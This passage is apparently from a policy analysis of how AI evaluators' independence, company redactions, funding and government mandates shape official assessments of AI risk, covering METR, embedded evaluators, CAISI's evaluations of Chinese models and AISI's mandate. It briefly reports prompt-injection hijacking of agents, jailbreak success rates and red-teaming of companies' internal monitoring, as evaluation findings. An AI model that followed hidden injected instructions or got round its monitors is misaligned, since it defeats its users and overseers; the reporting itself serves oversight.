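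Confidentiality can cover a test's existence as well as its contents. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of sensitivity. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do, when they will test it and which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules protect real secrets, but they may also prevent a tester who has been refused time or access from complaining in public.

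After the testing, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although METR had needed approval for some earlier reports. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. They could also have details about themselves redacted or made anonymous, and METR disclosed these redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

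Any of the four companies could also have withdrawn without explanation at any time before approving the use of its information, and readers might never have known that it had taken part. A company could therefore have left if the testing went badly, which gave METR a reason to keep all four satisfied until the end.

METR acknowledges that this affected its work. It needs good relations with the companies, so it offered them the silent exit and challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but flattering claims need the same scrutiny. Pillar's managers failed to apply it evenly and asked tougher questions about unwelcome drafts. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that a company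 dictated them.

Money doesn't explain METR's caution, because donations fund it. METR's *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. No company could bankrupt METR by cancelling a contract, but it couldn't do this work without the companies' models. Even so, it has published unwelcome findings. Its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and later another three attacking OpenAI's, and reported new vulnerabilities in both.

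### Embedded evaluators and the dispute over publishing

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). They would work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted them to check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. But the evaluators would be less independent than those supervisors, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its supervisor to leave.

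OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and the precautions under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

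This fear is reasonable, since the same few organisations assess several competing companies. But an employee may speak less openly to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. When it does, nobody can fully satisfy both the company and the evaluator.

Evaluators had already published their own terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories. It asked for full editorial control and direct contact with company boards. It accepted redactions to protect intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, but only through a time-limited process. It also asked for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering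 report. The intelligence record supports this last request, since protecting the text of an assessment did little for Collins and Langan-Riekhof.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees received desks and company equipment, and that Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The forum's letter would also exclude any evaluator that does other significant business with the company, a condition a large consultancy may find harder to meet than a charity.

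The first major result appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Repeating the calculation with models from all developers gave only 1.4 times, so outside data provided a partial check.

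METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This may well be true, because evidence of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they still have to rely on METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says often had several plausible readings.

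Access also allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate similarly omitted doubts, with far graver consequences. In Anthropic's case, an outsider had read both versions and could point out the difference within months.

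OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, since each evaluator gets only some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers have. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions limit what readers can judge.

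Apollo's terms are stricter for information from OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken employees, but it also gives the company influence over the evidence that insiders are best placed to provide. An intelligence agency would not ask a foreign ministry to confirm an informant's account before reporting it.

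Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor that OpenAI could buy has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with it.

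### An industry-funded standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent American body to test frontier models. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and which polices them under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing models in the United States. Nguyen and colleagues note that within three days the White House was reportedly considering a similar plan. The head of a company that the new body would test therefore helped shape the discussion of its rules from the start.

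The objection is based on the experience of credit-rating agencies, which investors rely on to judge how safe a bond is. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the company issuing a bond usually paid the agency that rated it. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be lenient. Many mortgage securities with top ratings turned out to be nearly worthless. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluators.

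Defenders of the FINRA model can reasonably reply that a dissatisfied company has no competing body to turn to when every company must join the same one. But this applies only once membership is compulsory. During the voluntary period, companies could stay away, and the body would be setting its first standards while trying to attract them. FINRA also has safeguards, since its rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry members and a government agency supervises it. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a body of this kind could work, but critics of FINRA worry that public members' own interests can shift over time and draw the board away from public priorities.

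Nguyen and colleagues propose keeping industry money away from the people who define what counts as safe. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service would do the evaluations. The same multi-year agreement would cover both funding and access, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. This takes METR's experience into account, because financial independence doesn't help an evaluator much if the company can still take away the model.

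The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses the credit-rating problem more directly. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies and assign an auditor to each job. Companies would still pay, but an auditor who annoyed one of them would have less reason to fear losing the next job. The fees would be voluntary, however, so a company unhappy with its auditors might stop paying.

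### Access guaranteed by law

A legal right of access would remove the company's simplest threat, which is to withdraw access. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that outsiders at most AI laboratories can ask questions, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. It adds that banking supervision also began by agreement and only later became law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now wants legislation as well, and includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among the principles it should cover. A company that already admits evaluators has a commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same, but that doesn't make the proposal bad.

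EU law already provides a right of access. American legislators have preferred independent verification organizations, which are government-licensed private expert bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues describe how much the laws differ. California's, passed in September 2026, lets the state approve such organizations but doesn't require any developer to use one. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits for catastrophic risks. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require an assessment every six months by organizations licensed through the Commerce Department.

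A legal duty to be audited, such as the one in Illinois, changes several of the points a company and its auditor would bargain over in a voluntary agreement. The company can't withdraw silently, because a missing report would be a warning. The law can also set a minimum time for testing and limit what the company may redact. But the company will still know far more than its auditor about where to look, and if it chooses and pays the auditor, the credit-rating problem remains. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe waiting periods when moving between company and audit jobs, and use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Several people making such proposals run evaluation organisations that could gain business from compulsory audits, though their criticism of existing contracts agrees with what METR reports about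 its own contracts.

A legal right of access also gives more power to whoever administers the law. If the Commerce Department licensed the evaluators, they would depend less on the companies and more on the department. An official could punish evaluators for an unwelcome finding by delaying a licence, without changing the report. The evaluators would then need the same protections from the government that intelligence analysts need.

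## Overstating and understating AI risk in official assessments

Governments can have reasons to overstate or understate AI risks even without pressure from companies. An official may want a rival country's models to look dangerous and domestic models to look safe, and the same testing centre can supply material for both claims.

### Measuring an assessment against its evidence

Threat inflation means describing a danger in an official assessment as greater than the authors' evidence supported when they wrote it. Threat deflation means describing the danger as smaller than that evidence supported, or leaving the danger out. Either can result from an honest mistake.

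An assessor can be careful about how likely a danger is while exaggerating how large it would be, or the reverse. Tests of AI models mostly measure what a model can do when asked, which is narrower than either likelihood or size. If testers show that a model can write working attack code against a web browser, they have learned about its ability, but very little about how many criminals will use it or how well the victims will defend themselves. A summary overstates the evidence if it forecasts attacks from this result alone, however good the test was, and understates it if it dismisses the result because nobody has yet attacked anyone with the model.

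Assessors can warn of a worst case without overstating the risk if they label it as a worst case. "If thieves stole this model and removed its safeguards, they could shut down a regional power company" describes what could happen under certain conditions, and emergency planners need to know that. A minister overstates the risk by repeating the warning without the conditions, and assessors overstate it by treating a possibility as a finding, as Team B did with Soviet submarine detection.

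The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) came close to doing this in a November report on Chinese models, written with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party. One of its findings is that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is possible, since a developer could hide a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances. But no clean test result could count against the claim, and the claim applies equally to American models.

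### Who gains from overstatement and understatement

Security agencies have an incentive to overstate threats, because the public blames them far more for missing an attack than for warning of one that never comes, and a growing threat helps justify a larger budget. Safety researchers who live on grants have a similar incentive, because donors will give more to prevent a catastrophe than to study a minor problem. Ministers trying to attract data centres and AI companies, however, would rather hear that the risks are under control.

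Companies may want to overstate or understate risk, depending on the audience. A regulator who learns that a model is dangerously good at hacking may delay its release, while an investor may conclude that the model is powerful. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai warned in August that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter it. If the warning was accurate, the delay was responsible, though announcing it was also good advertising for the model.

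American companies can profit from alarm about models with downloadable, or "open", weights, because the leading ones are Chinese and cost less. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they feared the competition. Mozilla has long promoted open software, so he has a stake in the debate too.

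People who want the United States to race China benefit from claiming both that China is close behind, which makes the race urgent, and that Chinese models are poor and unsafe, which gives buyers a reason to avoid them. These claims are hard to reconcile. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025) called the Chinese company DeepSeek a "profound threat" and opened with an unnamed American AI executive's estimate that the US led by about three months. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". Both treated DeepSeek as dangerous. The committee's complaint that the app sends users' data to China would hold whatever the size of the US lead, but the argument for racing can't rely on both estimates.

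### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

Lutnick was introducing the first big evaluation of Chinese models by the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

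The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar work. CAISI also tried to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow those instructions. That model also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

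The most hostile response came from Eric Hartford, who has a stake in the subject because he builds AI models without the usual restrictions. He called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He pointed out that CAISI had found no hidden spyware and that a company running the downloaded weights on its own computers sends nothing to China. He also objected that outsiders couldn't check the private benchmarks, that CAISI hadn't tested American models for American bias, and that it had left out other open models, which tend to have weaker safeguards.

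The last objection is partly wrong, because CAISI included gpt-oss, an open-weight model, though it left out others such as Meta's Llama. Hartford's points about spyware and local use are stronger, but neither disproves the jailbreak results. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had found much the same months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that they tried 50 jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's R1 and it blocked none of them. CAISI also drew its security figures from DeepSeek's most secure model, and a less secure one would have made the contrast greater.

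The evidence for "trailing far behind" is more mixed. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for several of the same models on eight benchmarks. On one test of general knowledge, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 89.0% and the best American model 90.2%. On a set of hacking challenges, the scores were 40.0% and 73.5%. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison that, like V3.1, had open weights, on six of the eight benchmarks, all but the two cyber ones. Lutnick's statement reflected the large gap in hacking, but not the small gap in general knowledge or V3.1's lead over gpt-oss on most benchmarks.

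He also treated the cyber results purely as good news. If American models are much better at hacking, they are also more dangerous when someone steals or misuses them. Even if CAISI's testers did nothing wrong, an official who presents a rival's weak safeguards as a national danger and American models' greater hacking ability as a national triumph uses the same results to overstate one threat and understate another.

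Congress and the press then broadened the claim. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted one reaction claiming that CAISI had confirmed that "PRC models are easier to subvert", although CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's models.

### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's later work is more favourable to the Chinese developers in places, and more careful in its wording.

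| Published | Model and developer | General ability | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks | Matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English; few downloads |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Similar to GPT-5, about eight months older | Cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
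| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Similar to GPT-5.2, about six months older | Probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models; answered more sensitive biology questions than American models |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot), cyber only | Above GLM-5.2, well below the leading American models | Safeguards did not prevent attempts at offensive hacking |

CAISI (2026) calculated DeepSeek's lag using item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from 16 benchmarks and 35 models and put the abilities on a scale where 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored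 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The lag is the time since American models first reached V4 Pro's level.

A single figure like this hides a lot of variation. V4 Pro came within six points of GPT-5.5 on all five science and mathematics benchmarks, but fell more than thirty points behind in abstract reasoning, hacking and one software test. Two of those three benchmarks aren't public. Hartford's complaint applies here too, but CAISI has a good answer, since developers can train a model on public questions more easily than on secret ones. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had appeared only about two months behind. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. That doesn't settle whether it chose the right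 benchmarks or should have weighted its five subjects equally.

CAISI's cost result is further evidence of good faith. In 2025 the Commerce Department advertised that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. CAISI later reported that V4 Pro cost less on most benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows similar care. CAISI used Z.ai's own recommended prompt for the mathematics tests because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. In its summary, CAISI called the safeguard results "mixed". GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly available hijacking attacks, but it never refused to help develop attack code on ten test tasks. CAISI warned that its safeguard tests gave only a lower bound on misuse, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals.

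CAISI turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure capability and turned them on to measure safety. Each choice makes sense alone, but the capability comparison compares a Chinese model that anyone can download with versions of American models that the public can't use. A reader who sees only the summary charts may miss this.

Other governments can check some of these results. In its own tests, UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes added that the simulated network had no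 active defenders and that their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 was based on a single benchmark. Britain has its own interest in good relations with Washington, but having a second team involved makes a simple distortion harder to hide.

Careful individual reports can still add up to a misleading picture. The named models assessed in 2025 and 2026 on NIST's list of the centre's recent output are all Chinese. Before it became CAISI in June 2025, the centre had worked with its British counterpart on a public, pre-release evaluation of an American model. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Assessments of Chinese models, which use American models as the standard of comparison, kept appearing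 in July and August. Pillar warned that reporting becomes lopsided in this way when leaders keep asking for reports on one side of a question.

### The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

In their March 2026 survey of threats to the country, U.S. intelligence agencies devoted about a page of the yearly report to AI, most of it about competition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). They wrote that leading in AI gives the United States "first-mover advantage", and that China is its most capable competitor and aims to overtake it by 2030. On the dangers of the technology itself, they wrote that humans must keep control of the machines, and that military and intelligence uses carry risks that need careful engineering before wide deployment.

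They don't estimate how likely any of these risks is. Elsewhere in the same document, they expect the number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they grade many other judgments with words such as "probably" and "almost certainly". The AI passage has no such grading. It mentions that AI could help design weapons and influence cyber operations, but the sections on cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction don't discuss this. The weapons section warns that biotechnology could produce novel biological threats, but AI isn't among the contributing fields it lists.

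Some of this has fair explanations. The agencies focused on the most direct threats of the coming year, and they stopped collecting information on 14 March. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in AI hacking ability in April, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the agencies can't be faulted for missing those. They also deal mainly with foreign threats, and they offered policymakers more detail in classified form. Still, they knew that AI could matter for weapons and hacking, and they mildly understated the risk by leaving AI out where a reader would look for it.

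Nothing in the document shows that anyone removed a stronger passage, but its foreword credits falling migration to "President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border". Such praise is unusual from agencies that must stay out of policy. Whoever wrote that knows what the president likes to hear, and would also know that his administration wants American AI to win.

### Racing and the threshold for safety

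Critics of race rhetoric argue that it leads governments to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. One can make the argument with a simple calculation. Suppose an official can delay a model's release to let its developer fix a fault. Let p be the chance that the fault causes a serious accident, H the harm from that accident, and C the loss from the delay. She should delay when pH > C, or equivalently when p > C/H. If H is 100 and C is 1, she should delay any model with more than a 1% chance of a serious accident.

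Now her advisers persuade her that a delay would also help China take the lead, and she raises C to 5. Her threshold becomes 5%, and a model with a 3% risk goes ahead. Overstating the foreign threat changed her decision, even though the safety assessment stayed the same. Testers who come to share her belief may also hesitate to publish a damaging finding about an American model, for fear of helping a rival.

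One reply is that the competition is real. If a delay really causes a loss of 5, then 5% is the right threshold and the official was too cautious before. The evidence for a close race has also improved. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had passed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, which ranks models by which answers users prefer, at a 40% lower cost. Less than three months earlier, CAISI had put DeepSeek eight months behind, which The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented as bad news for China. CAISI's own estimates also moved, with GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and about four months behind in hacking.

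This reply justifies taking the race into account, but how much weight the race deserves depends on the size of the lead. A month of extra testing uses up an eighth of an eight-month lead and a third of a three-month one, though many tests take less than a month. People who want speed therefore benefit from any estimate that makes the lead look shorter. At least one Chinese company has also been willing to wait. Z.ai delayed for two weeks, though that is weak evidence about the other companies.

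AISI instead treats the same gap as the time defenders have to prepare, with help from the best closed models, before similar hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. On this reading, a short lead is a reason to speed up defensive work, but it gives an official little basis for deciding whether to skip a safety test at home.

### Detecting bias in a run of forecasts

Outsiders without access to an agency's drafts or emails can't tell from a single estimate whether the agency inflated a risk. Even if the agency is unbiased, an attack it gives a 70% chance will fail to happen three times in ten.

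A run of estimates is better evidence of bias than a single estimate. Suppose the agency gives each of 20 harmful events a 70% chance of happening within a year, and only 8 happen. If its estimates were right, it should expect 14, and the chance of 8 or fewer would be about 0.5% under a binomial distribution.

This assumes the events are independent. If all 20 forecasts depend on one assumption, such as the release of a particular Chinese model, they may fail together. In the extreme case, either all the events happen or none do, and a score of 8 or lower comes up 30% of the time. Someone also has to choose the forecasts in advance, or critics will pick the agency's worst guesses. Even a clear result doesn't distinguish deliberate exaggeration from poor forecasting. Economists run similar tests on governments' budget forecasts, with the advantage that results come in every year.

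Rare catastrophes don't provide such a record. Suppose an agency puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year when the true figure is 0.1%, a tenfold overstatement. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe is about 82% at 1% a year (0.99 to the power 20) and about 98% at 0.1%, so two quiet decades would be likely under either figure. It would take 299 quiet years for the run to be less than 5% likely under the agency's estimate. Understatement is just as hard to catch, since an agency that said 0.1% when the truth was 1% would probably look right for a generation.

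Using a forecaster's record to tell whether they overstate or understate risk is harder with AI, because the models will have changed completely long before enough forecasts have been tested to show a pattern. A good warning may also prevent the disaster, which makes the forecaster who gave it look like an alarmist.

Agencies can forecast more common events that would have to happen before a catastrophe. For example, they could forecast when an open-weight model will complete the institutes' simulated network attack in at least half its attempts. Kimi K3 succeeded in one in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven in ten, so the forecast could be checked within months. An agency might forecast these events well and still misjudge how often they lead to catastrophe, but forecasts that consistently erred in one direction would be a warning sign.

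Revisions to risk estimates can also be evidence of bias. A forecaster who knows that her next estimate will be higher should raise the current one now, so an unbiased agency's revisions should be hard to predict. Some decline is normal when the estimate is for an event happening by a deadline, and the deadline is approaching without it. But if an agency's estimates of domestic AI risk fall before each big investment announcement and recover afterwards, there is reason to suspect bias even if no catastrophe has occurred.

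Finally, an agency can test whether it treats foreign and domestic models alike. It could give two groups of analysts the same test results, telling one group that the model is Chinese and the other that it is American, and compare their summaries.

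## The mandate and which risks it leaves out

A government that would rather not hear about a danger can leave it out of an agency's mandate and so avoid having to alter its reports. An agency that is not told to study a risk makes no forecast that others could check, and it leaves no drafts or recorded dissents for an investigator to examine for bias.

Suppose an institute has ten testers who could study either cyberattacks or AI systems that manipulate voters, and the minister assigns all ten to cyberattacks. If she thinks cyberattacks are the greater danger, she has only set a priority, but if she fears that research on manipulation would embarrass her party, she has politicized the institute's work. The mandate and the reports on cyberattacks would read the same either way. Outsiders can still ask whether another body has the means to study manipulation, and how hard it would be to bring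 the topic back.

### Statutes, executive orders and ministers' letters

A mandate set by statute is the hardest to change. In the United States, Congress has to pass another law, and the president has to sign it unless two thirds of both houses override a veto. A British government with a secure majority can usually change a statute, but it must defend the change in Parliament. The EU AI Office has a statutory mandate, because the AI Act sets its tasks.

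A president can replace an executive order by signing another. In an order published in December 2025, Trump recalled that he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry" in his first week in office. A president can also decide alone what an order covers. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 concerns cybersecurity, judging by the tasks listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

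An executive order can't change a statute, however. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, reported that the State Department changed its emails, speeches, websites and job titles but kept the old term in legal language. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that the order defines super intelligence using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence until Congress passes a new one. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still using "AI" in December.

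A mandate set by a minister's letter or public statement is the easiest to change, because the minister can change it without a vote. The British and American testing institutes both received their current instructions this way.

### AISI's change from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said this matched what the public expected of such a body, though he cited no evidence.

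In the letter, Kyle also added to the institute's work by setting up a team to study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office and telling the institute to test models wherever they came from. He kept in the mandate the possibility that a model might cause harm without anyone misusing it, citing the International AI Safety Report, and wrote that Britain could not ignore such risks.

Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with the dropped topics elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI responsibly. As he describes them, these programmes only partly cover bias, because neither tests frontier models for it and reports the results, and neither is about freedom of speech.

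Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the American institute until January 2025, thought the British change was only branding, with nothing "deeper down below" (Reich, 2025, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*). Kyle's letter supports him on weapons, hacking and loss of control. But if AISI's later reports don't mention bias, that doesn't mean its testers looked for it and found none.

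### The American centre under three names

Congress never authorized or funded the US AI Safety Institute. Reich recalls that the Commerce Department paid for it with "couch change" left in its budget, and that one of his main qualifications was that Stanford paid his salary. The Biden administration had persuaded leading companies to let the government test new models before release, and it created the institute to design and run the tests. Most of the tests covered national security risks: biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves without human help. The institute was also meant to improve the science of AI safety and spread good practice at home and abroad.

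In late May 2025 the administration was planning to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. A draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). On 3 June, Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was to be the industry's main point of contact in government, and its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits nuclear weapons and self-copying models, though "such as" means they could still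 be included.

Which risks the centre can study depends on what "demonstrable" means. If it means that the risk has already been demonstrated, the centre can never be the first to discover a danger. If it means that a test could demonstrate the risk, the word excludes only speculation, and a tester could still check whether a model tries to escape its computer. The centre's leaders may choose the broader reading, but the statement does not protect them if the secretary prefers the narrower one.

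Two of the centre's other tasks could tilt its findings more directly. It must look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and malign foreign influence in adversaries' models, but has no matching task for American ones. This helps explain the one-sided test of political bias that Hartford complained about in the DeepSeek evaluation. The centre must also protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An alarming report on an American model would help foreign regulators argue for stricter rules, so the staff who write it have an official reason to prefer a mild one.

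In an opinion piece published the day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's wording somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised both to uphold national security standards and to stop them from limiting innovators.

The third name, CAISSI, was in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The stated purpose did not change, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as in June 2025, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

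The centre's tests seem to have changed less than its name. Under its original name, it set up a taskforce in which departments including Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security tested models for national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that the taskforce kept growing under CAISI and included more than ten agencies by May 2026. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, cites two people familiar with the centre as saying that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. Under its newest name, the centre has published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much a model helps someone do a task, and NIST is accepting comments until February 2027. The clearest change is the added attention to Chinese models, which the 2025 mandate requires.

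### For and against a narrow mandate

The best argument for a narrow mandate is that these bodies are small. A centre with $10 million a year can't study every way AI might do harm, and it will do better work on a few dangers its staff understand. Weapons and hacking also suit a government body because other agencies hold secret knowledge about them and can help design the tests. Testers can usually agree on whether attack code works, but they will find it harder to agree on whether a chatbot's answer about abortion is biased. A government that ruled on such answers could fairly be accused of policing speech.

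A narrow mandate may also help a body survive a change of government. In March 2025 Reich hoped that the American institute's focus on national security would protect it, since Trump had as much reason as Biden to worry about biological weapons. Lutnick did keep the institute. MacKenzie reported that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and attributed it to support from both parties and industry.

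But the centre survived without gaining much influence. Transformer describes it as "sidelined" and only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A body that drops awkward topics to survive is doing what Pillar's analysts did when they learned to write about something else. It needs no further threats because it has already given up the work that might have caused trouble.

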